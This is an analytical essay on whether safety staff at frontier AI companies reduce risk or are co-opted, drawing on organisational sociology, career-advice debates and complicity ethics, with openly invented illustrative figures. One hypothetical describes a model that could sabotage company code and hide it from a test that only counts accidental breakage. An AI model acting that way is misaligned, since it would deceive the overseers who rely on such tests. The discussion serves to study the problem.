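# When safety staff inside AI companies reduce harm and when they are co-opted

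## What safety staff do and what co-optation means

Safety staff at AI companies are employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm their employer's AI could do. They include researchers, testers, security engineers and policy writers. Many work at frontier AI companies, which build AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leaders of these companies have warned that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe.

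Some observers think safety staff in that setting make dangerous work safer, while others think they mostly make it look safer, which helps the company carry on as before. The second group fears what sociologists call co-optation, in which an organisation takes in critics or their representatives in a way that protects it from pressure without giving them what they sought.

### The main kinds of safety staff

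Alignment researchers try to get models to do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Another group writes and applies the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This group often helps write the report released with a new model, usually called a system card. Policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's positions on proposed laws.

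80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) considers nearly the same jobs promising for people who want to reduce catastrophic risk. It argues that people can reduce risk in these jobs even if the company as a whole increases it. Much of the argument is that insiders may get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than outsiders would, and that people designing a safety process work near those who will have to follow it.

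What counts as "safety" work is unclear, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers widely consider it an alignment technique, and it has helped developers control their models. But 80,000 Hours concedes that it has also arguably sped up the whole field, since a model that does what people want is a better product. Someone's job title therefore shows what they are meant to work on, but not what effect their work has.

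### One model from training to release

Take an invented model at a company with fairly typical arrangements. Real companies differ in the details and revise their rules often.

Safety staff have the least say before training starts, when executives and research leads choose the model's size, data and budget. An alignment researcher can ask to remove documents about making pathogens from the training data, but a research lead can refuse, perhaps because the model would get worse at ordinary biology. Security staff have more direct power. They control who can access the model's weights, so they can turn down a colleague's request without anyone's approval. Executives can still grant exceptions, and they set the security budget.

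After a model's initial training, further training shapes how it behaves. Alignment researchers often design part of this further training themselves, so their choices go directly into the product without another team having to accept their advice. When a change makes the model less useful, for example because it now refuses harmless questions about medicines, the product team objects and someone senior to both teams settles the dispute.

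Evaluators often test unfinished versions of a model when a launch date is already planned. They influence the release mainly through their results. If they find that the model gives real help with a weapon, the safety framework may require stronger safeguards before release. They can also cause a delay by insisting that they need more time. But managers decide how many days they get, and a result close to the framework's threshold is easy to dispute.

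The framework staff compare the results with the rules and send a recommendation to the company's leaders. A safety objection probably has its best chance of stopping the launch at this stage, but it is still only advice. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone the chief executive had named decided, and a safety committee of the board oversaw them. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy. At both companies, a person who could overrule the safety staff was also responsible for commercial success.

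Staff who write the launch report can push to include an unflattering result, while lawyers and executives can push for softer wording. Policy staff can warn that a government will react badly. Neither the report writers nor the policy staff change the model itself. After release, staff who watch for misuse can typically ban an account themselves but need an executive to withdraw the model. Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, so a person who blocks its release may not stop the company from using it.

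Outsiders can rarely tell how many people below the top hold a real veto, but some older interview evidence is discouraging. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on fairness and related problems at companies that develop or use AI. The interviewees struggled most often with a lack of accountability and with decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. The researchers then took their early findings to a workshop, whose first recommendation was to create veto power at several levels of the organisation. This suggests that staff at those levels usually lacked it. The interviews predate today's safety frameworks and dealt more with bias than with catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about an evaluator at a frontier company in 2026.

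### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its technical meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and made fertiliser across a poor region of the American South. It started with money and legal powers but little local support. Its leaders adopted a "grass roots" policy, promising to work with the people of the valley through existing local institutions.

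Selznick saw something less democratic in this. Betz's (1964) thesis on his theory of organisations, *Philip Selznick*, reproduces the original definition of co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". The agency had to adapt more to the local institutions that could help or obstruct it than to the people in general.

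Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs to look legitimate or to make the public easier to administer. It shares the appearance of power, or the administrative work that comes with it, but keeps the decisions. The valley's voluntary farmers' associations fit this description, because they gave ordinary farmers a part in running the agency's programmes but little control over their purpose. An organisation uses informal co-optation when it is under pressure from people who could do it real damage, and in this case it shares actual power. The agency gave the valley's established agricultural interests, above all the state colleges and their farm advisers, a real say over its farm policy. In return they protected the agency, and by Selznick's account it ended up taking their side on the use of land around its reservoirs and in quarrels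 with other federal farm agencies.

This makes Selznick's concept wider than the everyday insult, because in the informal kind of co-optation, the people an organisation absorbs change it. An AI company that sets up an advisory council with no access to test results is practising the formal kind. Giving its best security engineers control over who can access the model weights, because it can't risk losing them, would be much closer to the informal kind, and a safety advocate might be delighted with it. The formal kind also tends to be more visible, because it only works if people see it.

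The Tennessee case is still open to argument. Colignon's *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early history and of Selznick's book, puts much more weight on political conflict and outright domination. The distinction between sharing appearances and sharing decisions holds either way, because it doesn't depend on why this agency acted as it did.

Encyclopedia.com's entry on *co-optation* lists three reasons an organisation might want a particular critic: elite status, specialist knowledge, or the ability to threaten something the organisation cares about. A famous safety researcher could have all three.

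### Gamson's table

The sociologist William Gamson offered a more precise test of co-optation in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He studied 53 American protest groups and scored each on two separate outcomes. A group gained acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate voice, by consulting it, negotiating with it, formally recognising it or giving its members positions. It gained new advantages if the people it spoke for got what it was asking for. Of the four possible combinations, Gamson called acceptance without new advantages co-optation.

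The table below puts an invented safety team in each cell. "New advantages" here means changes in what the company does with its models.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | *Full response.* The evaluators have a seat at the launch meeting. They report that the model helps with a pathogen, and the company holds the release for five weeks while engineers fix the safeguards. | *Co-optation.* The evaluators have the same seat and a chapter in every launch report. They asked for more time before each of the last four launches, and all four went out on the planned day, unchanged. |
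| **No acceptance** | *Pre-emption.* The company refuses the security team a seat and ignores its memos. A year later, worried about theft, it adopts most of the controls the memos asked for. | *Collapse.* The company closes the team and drops the tests the team had designed. |

The two teams in the top row differ in whether the launch changed. An outsider could not see this from the organisation chart, because both teams have budgets, titles and a place in the meeting.

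Scholars disagree about whether the outcome in that row helps a challenger. Goldstone (2004) notes that Gamson counted leaving outsider status as a form of success, even for a group that had won none of its policy goals. A seat can be worth having because it may bring gains later. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe the possibility that contenders who work with an elite and gain no new advantages stop looking credible and independent, lose legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. On that account, a seat that brings no gains harms the critic, and waiting for gains makes the harm worse.

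The table fits employees imperfectly. Gamson's groups had members and stated demands, so a researcher could check the demands against the results. A safety team has a manager, and its members may disagree about what they want from the company. Some would settle for better tests, while others think the company should stop training larger models and would not count any launch delay as getting what they sought.

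### Legitimacy, decoupling and the counterfactual

Legitimacy is outsiders' belief that a company is acting acceptably and can be trusted. It helps the company hire, raise money and persuade legislators not to regulate it.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* how organisations seeking legitimacy can fill up with offices that do little. Law, professional opinion and public opinion come to define what a responsible organisation looks like. Organisations then adopt the expected departments and procedures, which improves their chances of survival whether or not the procedures work. For example, organisations took on safety and pollution programmes as these subjects became public issues with their own professions and laws. Having such a programme makes an organisation look responsible and helps it fend off claims of negligence.

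But the expected procedures often get in the way of the work. An organisation that enforces them strictly becomes less efficient, but it loses support if it abandons them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid this choice by decoupling, which means letting what they do diverge from their stated policy or formal structure. Inspection gets weaker, and everybody assumes in good faith that everybody else is doing their job. This can happen without anyone planning it. An AI company could publish a strict safety framework, staff it with able people, and still drift into a habit of finding that each new model falls just below the framework's threshold.

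The paper is theoretical and can't show that any particular safety department is ceremonial, but it does explain why a department's existence proves so little.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the person had not taken or kept the job. Suppose an evaluator finds the pathogen problem and the company delays the launch. If the next candidate on the hiring list would have found it too, this evaluator made less difference than it seems. People sometimes use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, arguing that it will happen anyway, so joining does no damage. 80,000 Hours thinks this excuse is weak because a job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so an extra person probably means extra work done. It also warns that how replaceable someone is is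 usually too hard to model to rely on heavily.

### A matter of degree

Later research treats co-optation as a matter of degree, so a team need not be either influential or co-opted, as Gamson's cells can suggest. Coy and Hedeen's *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* follows the American community mediation movement, which set out to settle disputes through local volunteers and became steadily more entangled with the courts. Coy and Hedeen divide that history into four stages, each with several steps, and describe degrees and dimensions of co-optation rather than a single point at which the movement was co-opted.

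The same person can also have influence and be co-opted. An evaluator might get a dangerous flaw fixed and a few days later see her test results quoted to a senate committee as proof that the company needs no regulation, though this wouldn't undo the fix.

Whether safety staff reduce harm or are co-opted depends on how much the company does differently because they are there, and how much outside pressure their presence relieves. Their motives and their employers' motives can't settle the question. An evaluator and the executive who hired her may both care a great deal about the risk, and the company's safety work can still be decoupled from what the company does. A sincere expert also reassures outsiders better than a cynical one would, so her sincerity can relieve more of the pressure on the company.

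## How to weigh one insider's effect on risk

Many people who take safety jobs at frontier AI companies rely on the harm-reduction argument that the dangerous work will go on anyway, so it is better to join it and make it safer. Whether this argument holds for one person depends on how much risk their work removes, how much unearned trust their presence gives the company, and whether they help it build more powerful models sooner. Each of these effects has to be compared with the effect of whoever would otherwise have had the job.

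### The case for joining

The career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is still one of the fullest statements of the case, though it is getting old. 80,000 Hours published it in June 2023 and heavily revised it in August 2024 because, it said, events in between had made it more worried about working for these companies. The review concludes that "it's complicated", since a job at a frontier company could be the best thing some readers can do, but some of the jobs could be extremely harmful. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

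Access is the most concrete advantage of being inside. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, gives examples of work that benefits from it. The obvious one is testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. Researchers also deliberately build models that misbehave, to test safety techniques on them, and look for ways to supervise a model that is better than its supervisors at the task.

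An insider's work can also reach the product more directly. If an outside researcher invents a better test, someone at the company has to read about it, decide it is worth changing their plans for, and then use it. If an insider invents it, their manager's job includes persuading the rest of the company to adopt it. This matters more if very powerful AI is only a few years away, since outside ideas may not reach companies in time. But the same post points out that most of the promising research programmes began outside the companies. A recent example is AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The non-profit Redwood Research pioneered it, and companies adopted it later. So insiders' advantage may be more in getting ideas adopted than in coming up with them.

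One person's work can also reduce risk at several companies if rivals adopt the same safety methods. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, which seems to have influenced the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced within the following year. The timing is consistent with this, but all three companies faced pressure from the same governments and critics, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar anyway.

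Finally, an insider can object when the company is about to do something dangerous. 80,000 Hours considers this a bonus and advises against making it a main reason to join. The new recruit is more pessimistic and expects that a newcomer might shift their own team's views but will find the organisation much harder to influence.

None of this requires the company to be good for the world. A philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design its models' character had said publicly that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading company can do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example for rivals or giving a credible warning of danger. But he was wary of counting on it to do such things if they would severely damage its business.

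He also didn't think the decision depended on whether Anthropic was good overall. An employee normally helps the employer do whatever it is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular job at such a company can reduce harm. He knew safety researchers at institutions he trusted less than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to work there.

### The case against joining

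Some people share these fears and conclude that nobody should take the jobs. They think a frontier company mainly produces faster progress towards AI that no one can control, and that most of its safety work either contributes to that progress or gives the company an excuse for it.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) argues that engineers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep enlarging models and connecting them to more of the world, so the people trying to contain the models can't catch up. In Remmelt's view, techniques for inspecting and steering a model also help turn it into a product, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Remmelt adds that managers can move a safety researcher to other work when competition gets fiercer, and that looking serious about safety helps the company recruit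 idealists, lobby politicians and win customers.

Safety work and product work clearly overlap. *When is AI safety research harmful?* adds a less obvious problem, that safety research can remove a company's commercial reason to hold back a dangerous product. Nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies, so its maker has a reason not to release it. If safety research fixes the visible failures but leaves a rarer and worse one, it may put a dangerous robot into more homes.

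Still, it would be odd to avoid work on stopping models from deceiving people just because customers prefer honest models. Almost any safety method that works will make a model somewhat more useful, so the test is how much risk the method removes compared with how much it speeds up AI development.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) reaches a similar conclusion by almost the opposite reasoning. It assumes that safety standards slow a company down. Without strong regulation, only cautious companies adopt them, so reckless ones pull ahead.

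A single safety technique is unlikely to both speed up AI development and go uncopied by rivals. If it improves the product, it speeds up whoever uses it, and rivals will want to copy it. If it takes extra time, as several more weeks of testing would, it doesn't speed anyone up, but rivals have little reason to copy it until a law or an agreement requires it. This also complicates the case that safety staff reduce harm, because the safety methods most likely to spread are often the ones that help companies build faster.

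It is also unclear how much a safety researcher's work speeds up AI progress. 80,000 Hours judged in 2024 that making models larger drove progress the most and that work after a model's initial training mattered less. That judgement is now dated, because companies have since made large gains in reasoning by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after initial training. Many alignment researchers work on this later stage, so their methods are now more central to the companies' business.

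80,000 Hours also suggests that slower progress now could be dangerous later, because computing power might keep accumulating and AI would then improve very suddenly once the software caught up. Remmelt objected that chipmakers expand because of demand from AI companies themselves. This seems a fair reply, since a company that hurries also buys more chips.

The critics' most serious charge is that no company has an adequate plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. The philosopher who joined Anthropic agreed. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build such AI was that somebody else would otherwise do it, and he supported a global agreement to hold off. So both sides can accept the charge and still disagree about whether he should have taken the job.

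Disagreement about an insider's effect on risk is mostly about whether the companies' safety methods have a real chance of working. If they have almost none, improving them removes almost no risk, and an insider mainly speeds up the company's work and makes the company more trusted. If they have even a modest chance, a tiny improvement matters a lot. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives on average. Thinking about careers won't help a candidate much until they have a view on this technical question.

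Derek Shiller questioned the critics' position in a reply to Remmelt, asking whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt said it depended on the work. Employees who narrowed what the models were for would be doing good, though leaders would probably not allow it. If a role was nearly ceremonial, Remmelt thought it would be better for the company to leave it unfilled and openly admit that it was being reckless.

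Shiller doubted that safety research at big companies was ceremonial, and thought that even a ceremonial post could be worth holding. The person in it would know what was going on, and colleagues building the models might worry more if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried. The person's objections would be on record, and someone would already be in place if the company's politics changed. These benefits are real, but most of them depend on somebody eventually acting on what they know, while the company can start using the person's reputation immediately.

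### Adding up the effects

A simple sum puts these arguments side by side:

Net risk reduction = (b − b′) − (a − a′) − (l − l′)

Here b is the risk that the person's work removes, a is the risk they add by speeding up development, and l is the risk they add by increasing trust in the company, which could, for example, make legislators less willing to regulate it. Terms with a prime mark are the same effects for the person the company would probably have hired instead.

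The figures below are invented. The unit is one hundredth of a percentage point in the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Term | Ordinary hire | Famous hire | What a candidate could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, risk removed | 1.0 | 1.0 | Whether the team's past work changed a model or a launch |
| b′, the same for the replacement | 0.6 | 0.6 | How long the post has been open and how strong the other finalists are |
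| a, risk added through speed | 0.4 | 0.4 | Whether product teams use the team's methods |
| a′, the same for the replacement | 0.3 | 0.3 | Whether the replacement would do the same tasks |
| l, risk added through trust | 0.3 | 0.5 | How often the company mentions its safety staff to customers and legislators |
| l′, the same for the replacement | 0.1 | 0.1 | Very little |
| **Net risk reduction** | **+0.1** | **−0.1** | |

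For the ordinary hire, the net effect is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = +0.1, or a one in 100,000 reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that reduction would save 80,000 lives on average. The famous hire does the same work but increases the risk, because a well-known name reassures outsiders more.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The ordinary hire's gain disappears if the replacement would have removed 0.7 instead of 0.6, or if the trust term rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and nobody can measure the inputs that precisely. If each of the three differences could be between half and twice the figure used here, the ordinary hire's result could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.65.

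There is some evidence for a, since staff usually know whether the product team has adopted their method, and for b, since a candidate can learn whether a security team closed a hole or whether an evaluator's result delayed a launch. Turning that evidence into a probability of catastrophe is guesswork. The evidence is weakest for the trust terms, because they depend on what legislators, customers and other recruits would have believed otherwise.

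People are also likely to misjudge b in their own favour. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that people overestimate how much they influence others and underestimate how much others influence them. If so, candidates will overestimate how much they will change the company. They may also remove less risk over time if pay and colleagues change their judgement.

I would not use a sum like this to make the decision, 

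but it does show where two people disagree. Remmelt would put b near zero and the other two effects high. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, so for those jobs it would put b above a.

The sum leaves out what the person would do instead. Suppose they could reduce risk by 0.2 at a government testing institute, after allowing for whoever else the institute might hire. Taking the company job would then be a mistake, even though it would reduce risk by 0.1. Such alternatives have become more common. 80,000 Hours lists the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests models, among others. Outside bodies like these can contradict a company in public.

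It also treats each person separately, although their effects don't simply add up. If one member of a team of fifty resigns, the company probably loses very little trust, but if all fifty resign, it could lose its reputation for safety. Each person's l can therefore look negligible while the team's is large. Remmelt similarly argued that treating the choice as purely individual is limiting, because a community that stopped endorsing these jobs could achieve what one refusal can't. But if all fifty left, the company would also lose their safety work, so a mass refusal makes sense only if that work was doing little or if the refusal would force the company to change.

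### Would someone else do the job anyway?

The excuse that someone else would do harmful work anyway also weakens the case for taking a safety job, because someone else would do much of the good too. If the replacement would be identical, all three differences are zero and it doesn't matter who takes the job.

One reply to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* tries to avoid this problem by arguing that the person hired instead would be less skilled and less motivated by safety, while the company would get nearly the same publicity from them. The point about motivation is sound, because someone who cares more about safety may remove more risk without speeding up development any more than the replacement would. The point about skill is less helpful, because a more skilled person may also do more to improve the product.

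The result depends heavily on whether the company would hire someone else. If it would leave the post empty, the terms with prime marks are all zero, so the ordinary hire's result rises from +0.1 to +0.3 and the famous hire's rises from −0.1 to +0.1. The famous person in the example should therefore refuse if a decent runner-up would take the job, and accept if nobody would.

Sources conflict on how easily a safety hire could be replaced. 80,000 Hours describes safety roles as very hard to fill, whereas *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes far more people wanting these jobs than the teams can take. Both could be true if most applicants fall well short of the standard. A candidate can ask whether the team has a fixed number of places or hires everyone who is good enough. Accepting an offer displaces someone else if places are fixed, but mostly adds a person to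 the team if they aren't.

The calculation can change for someone who already has the job. After several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, the company dissolved their team, so a person thinking of leaving shouldn't assume that a successor will carry on the work.

Another version of the argument defends taking jobs unrelated to safety. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. The adviser reasoned that one more person working on AI capabilities would increase that number by only 1/6,000, but could learn things that made them much more useful to safety later.

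But a small share of a large harm can still matter. If the work of those 6,000 people added six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe (another invented figure), an equal share would be a thousandth of a percentage point each, as much as the ordinary hire's entire net gain in the table. People at frontier companies also probably speed up AI development more than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule the argument out but is wary of it, because it could justify unethical acts. It recommends avoiding most non-safety jobs at these companies unless the candidate greatly trusts the leadership.

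### George the chemist

80,000 Hours adds that if someone believes a job is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it themselves, even if someone else would do it otherwise. The sum omits this consideration because it includes only differences in outcomes.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George is a newly qualified chemist who can't find work, and his family is suffering for it. He opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone whose research would produce more dangerous weapons. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, seems to imply that George should accept.

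Williams was making a broader point than that this answer is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes him as saying that such examples, though very schematic, show how a theory can ignore or distort people's experience of moral life. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do when we fail to stop them. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to these weapons as one consideration among others, which he should set aside whenever the others outweigh it. Williams thought that a person who treated their deepest commitments this way would lose their integrity, meaning the unity between what they care about and what they do.

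The obvious objection is that George's integrity does nothing for the victims if the rival's weapons kill more people. A utilitarian can also give some weight to his commitment, since abandoning it might make him miserable and would end years of useful opposition to such weapons. But this treats the commitment as one more consequence to weigh against the others, which is what Williams objected to.

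George's position also differs from that of most safety staff because he would be making weapons, only less eagerly than his rival. An evaluator looks for dangers so that others can fix them. She may have wanted to do this for years, so taking the job could express her deepest commitment. George is more like someone who thinks it is wrong to build these models at all but takes a job improving them to keep a more enthusiastic engineer out.

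The philosopher who joined Anthropic is somewhere in between. He believed no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive, yet he went to work for one he thought was doing so. He was there to make the models safer, but he would still have to decide whether he could take part in the project.

### Complicity

A person can reduce harm overall and still share some blame for a wrong. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), by the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that causes part of the wrong or could have done. It classes people who carry out a wrong together as more than complicit, since each bears full responsibility, and people whose involvement has no causal effect as less than complicit.

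On this definition, safety staff are complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. Someone who thinks building frontier models is acceptable has no reason to worry about complicity unless the company does something worse. For someone who thinks it is wrong, complicity is a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

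*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their account, sets this out as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has no real choice, so the teller's responsibility and blame are both zero. An AI evaluator with other job offers does have a choice. The first half of the formula can be above zero for her even if she doesn't share the company's purpose and would rather it stopped building larger models. If she wants her employer to win the race, the second half adds to her blame.

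This formula leaves out the risk she removes. Speeding up development and lending trust both count as contributions to the wrong, and fixing a dangerous flaw doesn't cancel them. The fix matters later, when we judge whether the act was right. Lepora and Goodin call the blame they are measuring *pro tanto*, which means it counts against the act without settling that question. If every alternative is worse, a complicit act can still be the best choice.

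Lepora and Goodin's hardest case comes from the refugee camps that formed in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. When cholera broke out in a camp of 850,000 people at Goma, aid organisations rushed in, and their doctors treated people who would otherwise have died. By Lepora and Goodin's account, the aid effort also strengthened the Rwandan army groups among the refugees. The leaders of these groups had taken part in the genocide, and recognition from the aid organisations and the camps' United Nations managers helped the groups take control.

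The aid organisations did harm partly because their recognition helped an army that had committed genocide, and better medicine would not have prevented that. They could have tried to deliver the same care while giving the army less recognition. A safety researcher could similarly do the work but refuse to appear in the company's publicity or lobbying. The comparison is limited, since an AI company has not committed genocide and the benefits of safety research are much less certain than those of treating cholera.

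Some philosophers give less weight to the size of a person's contribution. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) examines wrongs that a group commits although no single member is guilty of the whole. It starts from Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, which roughly holds that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does, however little difference their own part made. Under this principle, people cannot excuse their part by pointing out that someone else would have done it.

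Deciding what counts as taking part is difficult. A researcher who designs the training of a more powerful model is clearly helping to build it. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying the model may think she is guarding the public, while her employer thinks she is protecting its property. Her intention matters under Kutz's principle, but people can easily misreport their intentions, even to themselves. She could test hers by asking whether she would still do the job if it kept delaying the company's launches.

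## How employees change a company from within

Few safety staff can order a colleague to change anything, so most of their influence comes from persuading people who have other goals. Employees with other causes, such as cutting pollution or ending discrimination, have been in the same position for decades. Management researchers use the term "insider change agents" for employees who try to move their employer towards a social aim outside its core business.

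*Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges* (Heucher, Alt and colleagues, 2024) brings together five bodies of research on employees who push for social and environmental change inside their companies. These cover employee activism; "issue selling", or getting managers to pay attention to a problem; tempered radicalism; employees' part in their company's social responsibility programmes; and "social intrapreneurs", who start socially useful ventures inside a company. The review covers 409 articles, according to a summary from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*.

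The term "tempered radicals" describes many safety staff fairly well. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause that conflicts with its dominant culture. They want fundamental change but also want to keep their jobs, so they pursue it moderately. Meyerson and Scully thought this divided loyalty was useful, because such people understand the organisation and can still criticise it. It is also tiring, and the easy ways to end the strain are to leave or to stop caring about the conflict.

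A safety employee becomes a change agent when she wants the company to do something it hasn't already decided to do. Running the tests her employer asked for doesn't make her one. *Defining occupational activism in an era of corporate social responsibility*, a conference paper from August 2026, warns against applying the idea of insider activism too broadly to jobs related to social change.

### Noticing a problem and selling it to managers

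A hypothetical evaluator notices that her colleagues start using each new model weeks before her team tests it. The models can edit the company's code, and she worries that one could sabotage that code and hide the sabotage. She wants the company to test each model for this before any employee uses it.

The evaluator first has to decide whether she can do anything about the problem. *No job title required* (Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom, 2026) puts this kind of preparation first in its list of what change agents do, followed by motivating colleagues, building coalitions, finding resources, carrying out the change, evaluating it and coping with the frustration. Choosing a manageable issue is sensible, but it rules out some remedies before anyone has objected to them. The evaluator may think the company shouldn't be building such a model at all, but she will probably never say so.

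*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. Several described a case in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to propose to a team whose job is to add AI.

Someone also needs time to look for problems. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019, 11 were doing responsible AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 were doing it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for use. Managers were sometimes less interested in looking for problems. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed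 and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Next, the evaluator has to describe the problem in terms that managers accept. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, whom they call Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, a goal everyone could support. The evaluator might point out that an untested model could break the company's code and set engineers back by days.

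This is true, and her manager approves the test. An engineer then builds one that counts how often the model breaks the code by accident. A model that sabotages code on purpose and hides it could get an excellent score. The evaluator hasn't got the test she wanted, even though nobody lied to her or refused her anything.

The business framing does more damage when safety and profit conflict. James, a doctoral student in the same study, interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team wanted to slow some of that activity to prevent harm. Because they had accepted money as the measure, they had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it, which they had little chance of proving. James saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

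Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues appealed to reputation, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. This gives a company a reason to fix problems that a journalist could discover, but that reason is much weaker for a model that only employees use.

Even companies that have formally adopted social goals may expect insiders to justify every project by existing business measures, and Alt and colleagues warn that the most ambitious ideas then get trimmed before anyone tries them. Their example of an idea that was nearly lost is M-PESA, a mobile banking service for people without bank accounts. It began as a small social responsibility project that didn't interest the directors, and it survived because the team found money elsewhere. They advise insiders to change what counts as good business, but admit that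 this depends on leaders changing incentives and performance measures. A single evaluator can't change those, but she can write down exactly what a test must detect before she starts pitching it, so that she doesn't end up designing the test to fit the pitch.

### Finding allies: two hospitals under the same rule

The best evidence on how allies help comes from surgery. In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) compared how two American teaching hospitals, which she called Advent and Bayshore, responded to a rule that limited trainee surgeons to 80 hours a week from July 2003. Trainees had been working 100 to 120 hours. Both hospitals started preparing a year early, and Kellogg observed them for 15 months.

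Interns, who are first-year trainees, worked the longest hours because they did all the routine work, such as paperwork and gathering patients' data. Both hospitals created a night team so that interns could hand over unfinished work at 6 p.m. and go home. But the night team's members were mostly more senior trainees, and by surgical custom a junior never asked a senior to do routine work.

The directors of surgery at both hospitals supported the change, partly because they could lose their accreditation. Many surgeons and senior trainees opposed it. Senior trainees gossiped about interns who handed work over, and some surgeons spent less time teaching those interns. Interns at both hospitals soon stopped trying.

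Supporters of the change then began talking among themselves at lunch, in corridors and in trainees' on-call rooms. They swapped stories about defying the old guard and worked out arguments for the new system. Kellogg took notes on 83 of these meetings at Advent and 66 at Bayshore, and the conversations were similar at both hospitals. After about five months, reformers at both openly challenged their opponents, and interns started handing work over again. Hostile members of the night team pretended to forget to do it. The reformers at Bayshore eventually gave up, while those at Advent kept going and won.

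| | Advent | Bayshore |
|---|---|---|
| Senior trainees who backed the change in private interviews beforehand | 12 of 28 | 11 of 17 |
| Where teams met each afternoon to review their patients | Private rooms or quiet parts of the ward | A lounge that other trainees used for work |
| Who usually came | The whole team, with the night doctor for part of the time | The intern and one more senior trainee |
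| Handovers that included routine work, before the change | 0 of 20 | 0 of 16 |
| The same, once a steady pattern had formed | 91% of 35 | 0 of 30 |

Bayshore had a larger share of supporters than Advent, but according to Kellogg, it lacked relational spaces, her term for private places where supporters of different ranks could work out the new system together. At Advent, the afternoon meetings served this purpose in months when everyone on a team happened to support the change.

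The meetings let the team agree on how to handle work that interns no longer had time for. An intern who no longer arrived at 4 a.m. couldn't write notes on his patients before surgery. At an afternoon meeting at Advent, the night doctor offered to write them, and the most senior trainee agreed that on busy nights they could wait until later in the day. At Bayshore, a night doctor had also offered to write the notes, but one night she didn't manage it. The team had never discussed the arrangement together, so the intern blamed himself, and his senior colleague blamed him too.

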